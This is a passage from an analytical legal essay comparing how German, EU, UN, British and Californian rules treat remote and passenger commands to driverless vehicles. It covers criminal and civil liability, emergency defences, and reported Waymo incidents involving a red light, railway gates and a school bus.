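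The new United Nations rules are less help with either example. Governments can object to UN Regulation 185 until late January 2027, and it is not binding before then. The parallel Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a different treaty, whose members include the United States and China. A country that votes for a regulation under that treaty must begin its own procedure for adopting it, but may end up with a different rule.

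Regulation 185 does not yet cover remote assistance, and the proposed guidance would explain the regulation without creating a duty to refuse commands. The ADS would still be driving during remote support, so it would have to brake for the motorcyclist. If a passenger asked to get out on the motorway, the manufacturer would decide how much farther the car should drive.

### Great Britain and California

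Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test for the vehicle, not for each command. The vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally", meaning to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle can therefore pass even though it will sometimes break a rule. However, a taxi that enters a one-way street against the sign is committing an infraction on purpose, not just running a low risk of one.

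The Secretary of State must consider a statement of safety principles when judging safety. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government called for evidence on the statement in June 2025, when it expected to put the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027. A careful and competent driver would normally stay behind the lorry. If a passenger shouted "stop now" on the motorway, the driver would head for the hard shoulder or an emergency area, and regulations forbid stopping on the carriageway except for reasons such as a breakdown, illness or another emergency. This standard gives sensible answers in both examples, but it is for approving vehicles and doesn't specify who must check a command.

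California came closer to a test for a single manoeuvre. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles introduced rules for deploying driverless vehicles in 2018, it made manufacturers certify that the vehicles would obey traffic law except when breaking it was necessary to improve the safety of occupants or other road users. This exception covers driving the wrong way at the blind bend, where waiting is more dangerous, but not on the ordinary street, where it only saves time. It would also allow a car to stop in a live lane if driving on were more dangerous, for example because of a fire. The car may therefore break the law only when the risk difference is negative, and even then it may not drive the wrong way if using a free gateway would be just as safe, because the breach would not be necessary.

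From July 2026, a 2024 California statute lets emergency officials send a manufacturer an electronic message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The vehicles must also have a voice link through which officials at the scene can talk to a remote operator. The message does not specify a route out, so if the only exit is the one-way street, somebody still has to decide whether those 40 metres are safe.

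### When a police officer gives the order

A police officer can make the wrong-way drive legal, but an operator probably cannot. Under section 36 of the German road traffic regulations, road users must obey an officer's signs and directions. These take precedence over all other orders and rules, including road signs, but do not release anyone from the duty to take care. If the officer waves the taxi into the one-way street and a child steps out, the taxi still has to stop.

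The German ordinance requires automated vehicles to recognise such directions and "take them into account" in their speed and course. It uses the stronger word "follow" for special speed requirements, such as those near schools. The difference may be accidental, but the weaker wording suits a vehicle that has to obey an officer and avoid harming people at the same time. It should not excuse ignoring an officer whenever the software is unsure, because a vehicle that stays put may be blocking an ambulance.

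If the officer telephones the control centre instead, the supervisor turns his request into a manoeuvre, and no. 5 applies. The vehicle must then check an order that it would have had to follow if the officer had used a hand signal. In practice the two cases may differ little, because the vehicle must avoid a collision in both. The supervisor should still ask the officer whether he has closed the far end.

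An English precedent closely resembles the example. In *Johnson v Phillips* (1975), a motorist refused a constable's order to reverse the wrong way along a one-way street so that ambulances could get through. The court upheld his conviction for obstructing the constable, holding that an officer may tell a driver to break traffic rules if this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property. The power depends on that purpose, so an officer could not have used it just to save a taxi passenger ten minutes.

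In California, a driver must obey a traffic signal unless an officer directs otherwise, and wilfully refusing an officer's lawful direction is an offence. If nobody is at the wheel, the officer has no driver to charge, but since July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its vehicle breaks a traffic rule. These rules don't require a vehicle to drive into someone because an officer has waved it on. A refusal is easy to defend if the vehicle has detected a person the officer may have missed, but much harder if it failed to understand the officer's direction.

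### Who decides, and by what test

| Rules | Who decides about the manoeuvre | Test | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The supervisor, then the vehicle if she has prescribed the manoeuvre | Traffic safety for the supervisor, danger to people for the vehicle | The vehicle goes into, or stays in, the minimal risk condition |
| European Union, 2022 text | The ADS proposes and the operator confirms | "Provided it is safe to do so" | The taxi is already stationary and stays there |
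| UN Regulation 185, not yet binding | Remote assistance still to be addressed | No settled test for a command | No settled rule for a refused command |
| Great Britain | The act doesn't allocate the decision | Acceptably safe, with an acceptably low risk of infractions | No special rule; the regulator judges how the vehicle performs |
| California, 2018 deployment rules | The manufacturer designs the response | A breach must be necessary for safety | No special rule for a remote command |

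Of the five, only Germany expressly requires the vehicle to refuse a human's manoeuvre. The vehicle's check protects the motorcyclist when the supervisor is seeing an outdated picture, and the supervisor's check protects him when the vehicle misjudges what it detects. When the same parked van blocks both views, neither check adds much, and the procedure should end in a refusal because the data are inadequate.

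California's exception deals better with the blind bend because it allows the vehicle to break a rule when obeying it is more dangerous. A good rule would combine the two by having the vehicle check the manoeuvre and compare its risk with the risk of staying where it is. An operator in a hurry can describe any blocked street as dangerous, so the exception should depend on evidence that waiting endangers someone, such as cars coming round the bend, and not on how long the taxi has waited.

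## Liability for the command, and the defence of emergency

A driver who goes the wrong way and hurts nobody may have committed a serious crime or only a minor traffic offence, depending on the country and on who else was on the road. This comparison of the rules starts with human drivers in both examples. A taxi driver goes the wrong way for the 40 metres of the one-way street needed to get past the lorry, and a motorist brakes to a halt in a live lane for no good reason.

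### Punishing danger without harm

Section 315c of the German Criminal Code, in an unofficial translation on the legal website Lewik, lists faults such as ignoring the right of way, driving too fast where visibility is poor and driving against the traffic on a motorway. A driver commits the offence only if he breaks these rules grossly and "carelessly" and thereby endangers another person's life, limb or valuable property. The German word translated as "carelessly", *rücksichtslos*, is harsher and describes someone who puts his own progress above other people's safety or doesn't care about it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or two if he caused the danger negligently.

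The danger has to be concrete, so someone who drives the wrong way along an empty motorway has not committed this offence. The taxi driver probably hasn't either, even if a motorcyclist has to swerve, because the clause on wrong-way driving covers only motorways and similar fast roads. He would commit the offence only if he also committed another listed fault, such as driving too fast past parked vans that block his view. Hard braking is not on the list, so the motorist risks prosecution under section 315c mainly if he fails to make his stationary car visible from far enough away, for example by leaving the hazard lights off. If he brakes to make the car behind crash, he commits a different and more serious offence.

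Ordinary traffic offences don't require danger. Passing a no-entry sign or stopping on a German motorway without an emergency can bring a fine even when nobody else is around. German law sometimes allows prison sentences on the same basis. Section 316, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 316 StGB*, provides for up to a year in prison for driving while unfit through drink, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was nearby. This is called abstract endangerment, and the legislature could treat wrong-way driving on motorways the same way.

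The British offence of dangerous driving falls between these two approaches. Under section 2A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives dangerously if his driving falls far below what a competent and careful driver would do, and if the danger of injury or serious damage to property would be obvious to such a driver. A court considers both what the driver could be expected to know and what he actually knew. A taxi driver who knows that a nursery in the side street closes at noon therefore can't argue in his defence that a stranger would not have known.

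Driving can be dangerous even when nobody else is on the road. The *Road Traffic Act 1972*, as originally enacted, expressly required courts to consider both the traffic actually on the road and the traffic that might reasonably be expected there. The current section doesn't mention traffic, but *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, tells them to consider traffic, visibility and weather. It gives deliberately disregarding road signs as an example of driving that may be dangerous. It lists braking without good cause under the lesser offence of inconsiderate driving, which requires that someone was inconvenienced. A motorist who stops on an empty motorway hasn't committed that offence, but may have driven dangerously if a lorry was likely to come round the bend.

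The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, has influenced the criminal codes of many American states. Under that code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Reckless endangerment means recklessly doing something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. Because of the words "may place", a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that anyone was actually in danger. But he does need to prove that the driver was aware of the risk, since a driver who never noticed it is at most negligent.

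The code gives no number for "substantial". Its official commentary uses the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but is his only chance of survival. The surgeon isn't reckless, because the risk is justified. A much smaller risk might be enough to make someone reckless if the reason for taking it is bad, although probably few courts would call 2 in a million substantial.

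| What the human driver does | German section 315c | British dangerous driving | Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives slowly up the one-way street, empty and with a clear view | No | Probably not | No |
| Drives up it between parked vans and narrowly misses a motorcyclist | Only if he commits another listed fault, such as driving too fast | Probably | Yes, if he knew he couldn't see who was coming |
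| Brakes hard on an empty motorway and stands in the lane | No, if the car is clearly visible | Possibly, because traffic may arrive | Possibly, if he knew traffic was likely |
| Brakes hard with a car one second behind | Not for the braking alone | Probably | Yes, if he knew the car was there |

A German driver's guilt under section 315c can depend on luck, because the same motorway drive is a crime only if another car happens to come, and otherwise a minor offence. The British test avoids this kind of luck, as the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that an injury or a death does not turn careless driving into dangerous driving. But luck still affects which charge they bring. Dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison, while causing death by dangerous driving carries up to life. The German rule at least reserves its heavier penalty for cases in which someone was actually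 in danger, and prosecutors don't have to work out what traffic a careful driver would have expected.

### The price of a precaution

Civil claims after a collision often turn on negligence, which doesn't require the person to have noticed the risk. He is negligent if he took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

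*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would have prevented and *L* the size of the loss.

In the earlier example, a fresh picture of the side street reduced the risk of a death from 1.5 to 0.26 in a million. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, asking for the fresh picture prevents an expected loss of $12.40 (1.24 in a million × $10 million). It takes about ten seconds of the assistant's and the passenger's time, worth perhaps 20 cents. An assistant who approves the drive on the old picture is therefore clearly negligent, provided he knows or should know how old the picture is.

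The formula also applies to the fleet company. If one command in ten relies on an outdated picture, software that blocks those commands prevents an expected loss of about $1.2 million over a million commands. The company is negligent if it could have bought that software for less. On the motorway, braking gently instead of hard delays the passenger by about 11 seconds, so braking hard with a car close behind fails the test by a wide margin unless those seconds are vital.

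The main objection, which Hansson raises against adding up expected harm, is that the burdens and losses fall on different people. Waiting behind the lorry avoids an extra risk worth $20. If ten minutes are worth $4 to each of 60 bus passengers, waiting costs $240, so under the formula the bus may drive, although the cyclist gets none of the $240. Defenders of the formula reply that a legal standard has to weigh costs somehow. That is right, but it doesn't show that the passengers' convenience should count in full. The formula is more convincing for precautions such as the fresh picture, which cost almost nothing, whoever pays. A jury may also hold the calculation against a company that has written down a price for a cyclist's life.

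### Who answers when the vehicle obeys

Once an ADS is driving, the criminal offences become harder to apply. A passenger who persuades a human taxi driver to commit an offence under section 315c can be guilty as an abettor, because German law punishes anyone who intentionally induces another person to commit an intentional unlawful act. An ADS has no intentions in this sense, so there is no such act to abet. German lawyers also generally hold that only the driver can commit an offence under section 315c, and the technical supervisor isn't the driver.

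If a remote assistant carelessly sends a driverless taxi the wrong way up a motorway ramp, and a family swerves into the barrier but gets out unhurt, section 315c of the German Criminal Code probably applies to nobody. If the family had been injured or killed, prosecutors could have charged the assistant with negligent injury or homicide, because anyone can commit those offences. The gap is therefore limited to danger that doesn't lead to harm. The Model Penal Code has no such gap, since reckless endangerment isn't limited to drivers. A remote assistant in another city could commit it by approving wrong-way travel on a one-way street while knowing that vans hide the far end.

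Great Britain has moved much of the responsibility from individuals to companies. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommended three new legal roles, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely adopted.

The authorised self-driving entity puts the vehicle forward for approval and is responsible for how it drives. It may be the manufacturer, a software company or a joint venture between them. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take the controls. This person is immune from prosecution for the way the ADS drives but remains responsible for matters such as insurance, loading and children's seat belts. If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed company must oversee its journeys. The act calls this company an operator, and in the taxi example it is the fleet company.

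If the taxi drives up the one-way street because an assistant mistakenly confirmed that it was clear, the fleet company is responsible for its oversight and the self-driving entity for the software. The two could blame each other, but one company may hold both roles. The commissions proposed regulatory sanctions for bad driving, including civil penalties, compliance orders and suspension of the vehicle's authorisation. They also proposed criminal offences for withholding safety information, with a more serious offence if someone is killed or seriously injured. This arrangement suits software errors, which may not be caused by any one person. It is less suited to an assistant who approves every request without looking, because a penalty for the company gives him only an indirect reason to be careful.

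The taxi passenger is neither the driver nor a user-in-charge. If he presses the stop button to block a motorway, English prosecutors might use section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which punishes anyone who intentionally and without reasonable cause puts something on a road where doing so is obviously dangerous. No similar charge would fit a passenger who presses it in panic, because he may have reasonable cause and the designers chose how hard the car would brake.

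An injured motorcyclist needs money before anyone has settled these questions. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper generally must compensate victims without proof of fault. In most American states, the injured person first has to work out whom to sue and for what.

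### Koopman on accountability

Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that many American victims may have no practical claim against anyone. A negligence claim needs a person who made a mistake. A claim over a defective product is slow, expensive and harder for the victim to win. If a company says its remote staff are only assistants and the vehicle makes every decision, it can present any staff mistake as a question about the product.

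He makes his argument by describing a series of small changes to a shuttle that runs on a fixed track through city traffic. At first, a human operator on board works an accelerator and a brake. If the operator drives through a red light and hits someone, he is responsible and his employer can be sued. The company then moves him to a control centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Later, it automates most of the decisions and connects him only when the shuttle can't tell whether a light is red or green. His button presses now pass through machine-learning software, which is practically certain to start the shuttle when he presses "go". Finally, the company renames him a remote assistant without changing the system.

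Koopman finds no step at which the human clearly stops being a driver, though at the last step the company claims he has. Koopman would impose a duty of care on anyone whose advice is very likely to change the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider, presumably reacting to it, lost control and fell, although nobody reported an injury. Koopman also mentions a later case in which a remote worker contributed to a robotaxi's failure to stop for a school bus.

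The industry maintains that remote assistance isn't driving. In a letter to the US senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo described the ADS as "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". A defender could add that an ADS which checks the advice differs from a machine that passes on a button press. An assistant who answers questions for many vehicles also can't watch the road as a driver does, so blaming him for everything that happens afterwards would be unfair.

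The industry's argument is the stronger one when the ADS can actually check the operator's answer. In the earlier example, an operator with a fresh picture wrongly said "clear" 50 times in 10,000. If the ADS has the detector that reports 95% of the people present, and its errors are independent of the operator's, it can catch about 47 of those mistakes. If a van hides the motorcyclist from both, the ADS catches none, and the operator's answer controls the vehicle just as Koopman's "go" button does. A court should therefore find out how many wrong answers the ADS would have rejected in that kind of situation, rather than rely on the assistant's job title.

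Koopman, who stresses that he isn't a lawyer, probably overstates how far the job title protects anyone. Negligence law also applies to people who aren't driving. Some American courts have held a person liable for carelessly waving another driver into traffic, and employers are usually liable for mistakes that their employees make at work. His practical argument is stronger, because the company holds the records that the motorcyclist needs to prove that an assistant was careless. These records show what was on the assistant's screen, how old that information was and what the software did with the assistant's answer.

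Some states have gone further, and Oklahoma, according to Koopman, makes the computer itself responsible. He calls this laughable because a computer isn't a legal person and cannot be held accountable. A rule that held someone who can pay liable would be more useful, even if it picked the wrong company, because companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract.

### When an emergency justifies breaking a rule

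An English driver who breaks the law to escape a serious threat can rely on the defence of duress of circumstances. The Court of Appeal set out its conditions in *R v Martin* (1989), in which a disqualified driver took his stepson to work because his wife had threatened to kill herself if he did not. A driver using the defence must have acted because he reasonably believed that he had good cause to fear death or serious injury. His response must have been reasonable and proportionate to the threat, and one that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have shared.

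In *R v Conway* (1989), a passenger told the driver to drive off because two men were running towards the car. The driver thought they had come to attack the passenger and drove away recklessly, but they were plain-clothes police officers. The Court of Appeal quashed the driver's conviction because the jury had not had the chance to consider the defence of emergency. A frightened passenger's command can therefore help to excuse the person who obeys it, even when the passenger is wrong about the danger.

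An emergency that doesn't meet these conditions can still help the driver. The Crown Prosecution Service doesn't treat an emergency by itself as relevant to whether the driving was dangerous. But prosecutors must also decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and in exceptional cases they may decide not to prosecute someone who had no other way of getting a sick child to hospital. The main factor is whether the threat to life was proportionate to the risk the driving created.

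German law has two separate emergency defences. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act is lawful if it averts a present danger that nothing else could avert, and if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger. Section 34 covers dangers to property as well as to life, and protects someone who helps a stranger.

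Section 35 covers only dangers to the life, limb or liberty of the person who acts, a relative or someone close to him. The interest he protects doesn't have to be greater than the one he harms. His act remains unlawful, but he isn't punished, because he can't be expected to sacrifice himself. He generally loses this defence if he caused the danger. A remote assistant can rarely rely on section 35 when she acts to save a passenger, who is usually a stranger to her, so she needs section 34.

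German courts don't allow anyone to weigh one life against another, but they can compare dangers, because section 34 expressly mentions the degree of danger. Suppose ten minutes' delay would increase a passenger's chance of dying by 1 in 100, and the wrong-way drive would add a 2 in a million risk of killing a cyclist. The passenger's danger is then 5,000 times as great, which is a substantial difference on any reading. If the drive instead had a 1 in 150 chance of killing the cyclist, the difference would not be substantial.

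Both countries' defences were made for people facing an immediate danger, whereas a designer writes rules for emergencies that may happen years later. The designer isn't acting out of fear, so duress of circumstances hardly fits, and English courts rarely accept a broader defence of necessity. Section 34 fits better because it depends on comparing two dangers, which a vehicle can do, and doesn't require fear. But a legislature that wants vehicles to break rules in emergencies would do better to allow it expressly, as California did in its 2018 rules, than to rely on courts to excuse it afterwards.

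### Fire, attack and illness

A passenger in a burning town wants the car to drive through smoke that the ADS is designed to avoid. The danger is present and serious, and most of the extra risk falls on the passenger, so obeying is easy to justify if there is no clear road out. If the only exit is the wrong way down a one-way street, the justification depends on oncoming traffic, because fire engines may be using the street to enter the town and a crash could block it for everyone behind. The fleet company can see where its vehicles are and sometimes knows which roads are closed, but the passenger may have to decide alone. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* points out that a natural disaster would produce many distress calls at once while also disrupting the emergency services.

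An attack is a harder case because moving the car may hurt the attacker. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that two people attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco late one night in May 2026, while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. They shattered the windscreen, and for about ten minutes he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. He thought his life was in danger. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that two men blocked another passenger's car and demanded her phone number. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) describes someone trying to cover a car's sensors while a couple was inside.

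The legal defence for a command to drive away depends on who is in the car's path. Self-defence permits necessary force against an attacker, so a passenger may be entitled to have the car push past someone who is breaking through the windscreen. A man who only stands in front of the car and asks for a phone number is probably not threatening enough to justify running him over. A cyclist behind the car has not attacked anyone, so endangering him requires the stricter defence of necessity. If the way behind is clear, reversing slowly up the one-way street avoids most of these problems. It breaks a traffic rule, but the danger to the passenger easily outweighs the small risk to others.

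A passenger may be mistaken about who is outside, as Conway's was. In Koopman's example, a passenger suspects that the officer stopping the car is an impostor and wants to drive on until an emergency dispatcher confirms the stop. An ADS could drive slowly to a busy, well-lit place during the call. This would protect the passenger from an impostor without making a real officer chase the car at speed.

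A medical emergency may justify driving the wrong way, but not stopping in a live motorway lane. If a passenger has chest pains in a taxi stuck behind the lorry, driving the wrong way may be justified when it gets him to hospital much sooner and an ambulance couldn't reach him as quickly. On the motorway, the same passenger needs a hospital more than a stop, so stopping in the live lane isn't an adequate means of helping him.

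Any of these passengers could lie, for example by claiming to have chest pains when they are late for a flight. In England, an assistant who reasonably believes the lie has a good defence, because reasonable belief is enough, but the passenger has none. The fleet company can't treat every claim as genuine once it knows that people are making false ones to get round traffic jams.

### Children and drunk passengers

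A driverless car is most useful to people who can't or shouldn't drive, but their commands are also the hardest to trust. Koopman answers cautiously for the eight-year-old and more generously for the fourteen-year-old, but leaves the boundary open. He notes that some American states issue driving licences to fourteen-year-olds in special cases. He also asks whether a vehicle should disable the override when an adult passenger is drunk, or whether it should be illegal to enter such a vehicle drunk. Requiring a sober, qualified adult would solve the problem but defeat much of the car's purpose.

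A ban on drunk passengers would be a mistake, because it would push people who have been drinking back to driving their own cars. Treating the emergency button as a driving control would also be odd, because a drunk passenger who pressed it because of smoke might then be driving while unfit, which is an offence under section 316 even if nobody was in danger.

A better approach is to separate what the passenger knows from what he is entitled to decide. An eight-year-old who reports smoke in the car is giving useful evidence, and so is a drunk adult who says that someone is smashing the window. Such reports are enough for the vehicle to slow down, check its smoke detector and call for help. But accepting a risk for other people requires judgement, so the vehicle should leave that decision to a qualified person at the control centre. If nobody answers, it should allow only overrides that are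 reasonably safe whoever gives the command, such as pulling over at the next safe place or moving slowly away from an attacker.

Koopman asks whether a passenger should be able to leave early or change the destination when a parent or someone else with authority over the passenger has chosen it. A fleet company could let parents forbid changes of destination, but no parent should be able to switch off a child's emergency call.

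### Through the crossing gates in San Diego

In November 2026, a Waymo reversed through the lowered gates of a railway crossing at the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* reports that it happened on a Monday, that the transit agency was investigating, and that Waymo didn't answer questions about it. TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* says the car was escaping a train and had no passengers on board. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian report that relays local television, may explain why the car was empty. According to security staff at the station, two passengers got out when they saw the gates coming down. The car then reversed, breaking the gate and its own rear window, and nobody was hurt.

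Breaking the gate was a good decision if a train was coming and the car had no quicker way off the tracks. A gate matters far less than the lives of people on the train, so a human driver who did the same would have a strong defence under section 34. He would still have to check behind him, because people wait behind closed gates, and knocking down a pedestrian to save the car would protect the lesser interest. If the car is empty, there are no occupants to save, but a collision can still injure people on the train.

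The defence doesn't cover how the car got onto the tracks. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier*, which gives the date as Tuesday 17 November, reports that the car had apparently made a wrong turn. If so, Waymo could be right about the reversing and still be liable for the turn. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, someone who recklessly or negligently created the emergency can't use the choice-of-evils defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. The distinction matters because a company that lost every defence after a first mistake would have a reason to leave its car on the tracks.

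None of these accounts mentions a human command. But an assistant watching the camera feed might have had to order this manoeuvre, and an ADS that treated a lowered gate as an absolute barrier would have refused. Stopping would not have helped, since the car was already stationary in the most dangerous place. In Phoenix the previous January, another Waymo passenger fled from a car on light-rail tracks as trains approached from both directions. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) reports that the car then reversed along the tracks. The purpose of breaking the rule is to get the car off the tracks, so a manoeuvre that keeps it on them is much harder to justify.

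### Liability for refusing

A company can be liable for a refusal if it owed the passenger a duty to act and the refusal caused the harm. English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, but a fleet company that carries a passenger in a vehicle he can't control owes him reasonable care. If he dies because nobody answered his call, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, they would need to prove a breach of that duty, a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable, and conduct bad enough to be criminal. If senior managers had organised the control centre so badly that calls regularly went unanswered, prosecutors could also consider corporate manslaughter.

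German law goes further and threatens up to a year in prison for anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. An assistant who watches an attack on her screen and does nothing could commit this offence, but calling the police might be enough if moving the car would endanger someone. A technical supervisor also has a statutory duty to release a safe manoeuvre, so refusing every unusual request does not protect her.

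In the United States, a passenger could claim that the company was negligent or that the vehicle had a defective design. To prove a design defect, the passenger would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a button that makes a stationary car move slowly away from an attacker. The company could reply that thieves would press the same button, or that the car might hit someone standing in front of it. These are reasons to limit the button's function by speed and by what the sensors detect, but they hardly justify omitting the button.

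Watson's experience shows how hard such a claim would be to prove. Waymo refused to give him the car's video of the attack, according to Barmann. Police recorded the case as malicious mischief and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A passenger in his position would need the recording to show that the road behind was clear and that moving the car would have ended the attack. If the recording showed people on every side of the car, it would be the company's best defence.

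A company faces little liability for leaving a taxi stuck behind a lorry on an ordinary one-way street. A passenger who loses ten minutes has suffered no injury, and the company has a good answer to a claim because the vehicle has a duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres. But once an assistant knows that the passenger has chest pains, or that cars are coming round a blind bend, the company needs as good a reason for leaving the taxi where it is as for moving it. It should record that reason as carefully as it records an approval.

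## How deployed and experimental vehicles handle dangerous instructions

Companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States say their vehicles check instructions from remote staff, although the German duty to do so doesn't apply there. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance as advice that the ADS "can decide to use or reject". In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, reports that all seven replied that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance.

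Of the two replies that Markey's office quotes, Zoox's is the stronger. Waymo wrote only that its ADS "can" reject a suggestion, which would be true even if the ADS accepted most bad suggestions. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant's information was out of date. The robotaxi can do this only if it detects the conflict. But it normally asks for help because it can't resolve some question by itself, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to that question.

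The replies are letters rather than test results, and all seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on that number. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or about one for every three miles. The real number could be a hundred times smaller. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous and the vehicles rejected 95% of those, 70 dangerous answers a week would get through at 1.4 million requests, but fewer than one at 14,000.

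### Delay and remote driving

Markey's office also asked how long information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote staff. The average one-way times given in the answers ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | None |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | None |
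| Nuro | 200 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | None |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None | None |

Even with a fast connection, an assistant's answer that the one-way street is clear may no longer be correct when the vehicle acts on it. A motorcyclist at 30 km/h covers 2.5 m during a connection delay of 300 milliseconds and 4.2 m during one of 500, but 83 m if the assistant takes ten seconds to decide.

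Delay matters more when the human controls the brakes. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the vehicle would cover the 40 metres of the one-way street in nine seconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With Motional's delays, a remote driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 10 metres to stop from 10 mph, compared with about 3.5 metres for an ADS that reacts in half a second.

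The check that companies describe for advice also doesn't apply to remote drivers, because they control the car directly. Nothing on board can correct their mistakes unless the car's own emergency braking stays active while they drive. Markey's office doesn't say whether Tesla keeps it active.

### A red light in San Francisco

A vehicle can check for collisions and still accept a bad command, as a Waymo robotaxi did in January 2024 when it drove through a red light on what Koopman calls an incorrect command from a remote operator. Waymo had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to the account NHTSA published (2024), the car was standing at a junction and began to move while its light was red. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The rider braked too,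 fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the stationary car without touching it.

Neither account gives the question or the exact answer. Koopman takes the case as a sign that Waymo's assistants help to decide what colour a traffic light is, so the question was probably about the light. It is also unclear whether the ADS could not identify the colour from the car's cameras, or identified red and let the assistant overrule it. The second failure would be much worse, because the ADS would have had the evidence it needed to refuse.

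In both cases, the ADS kept looking for other vehicles after accepting the command. The German memorandum divides the work between human and ADS similarly when a traffic light is faulty. In San Francisco, this monitoring prevented contact, but the rider still fell because he had to react to a car that should not have been there. A motorcyclist who meets a taxi in the one-way street faces the same risk.

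The public version of the crash report, which is partly redacted, doesn't mention a remote command and lists the type of driver or operator as "None", so anyone searching the federal data for bad commands would miss this case. Waymo says it filed the report because its passenger said the moped might be damaged. Without that comment, the company might not have reported the event at all.

### A school bus in Austin

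On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

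The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Nobody crashed. It was a clear day, so poor visibility probably doesn't account for an error by either the assistant or the cameras.

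The vehicle's own decision was right, but the human assistant's answer replaced it with a wrong one. The NTSB has not yet explained why the ADS accepted the answer. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the ADS requested help because other vehicles were passing the bus. If so, the four drivers who passed illegally may have made it look as if nobody had to stop, and the same traffic may have misled the assistant.

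Markey's office raises two other possibilities: that the assistant had no US driving licence, or that a slow connection gave him an outdated picture. The NTSB's facts make both less likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas assistants can work with just a local licence. The company's median delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus had been standing there long enough for four cars to pass.

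The question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that the assistant had misjudged either. A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, whereas the wrong "no" sent it past a bus loading children. An ADS could therefore require more evidence for "no" than for "yes", such as a second assistant's agreement or a clear view of lights that are not flashing. Waymo says that its ADS keeps using other available information after it receives an answer, but does not say how much contrary evidence the ADS needs before it rejects one.

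Waymo already knew that its vehicles had trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that federal investigators opened a case in October 2025 after a press report about an incident in Atlanta. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In December, a month before the assistant's wrong answer, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March.

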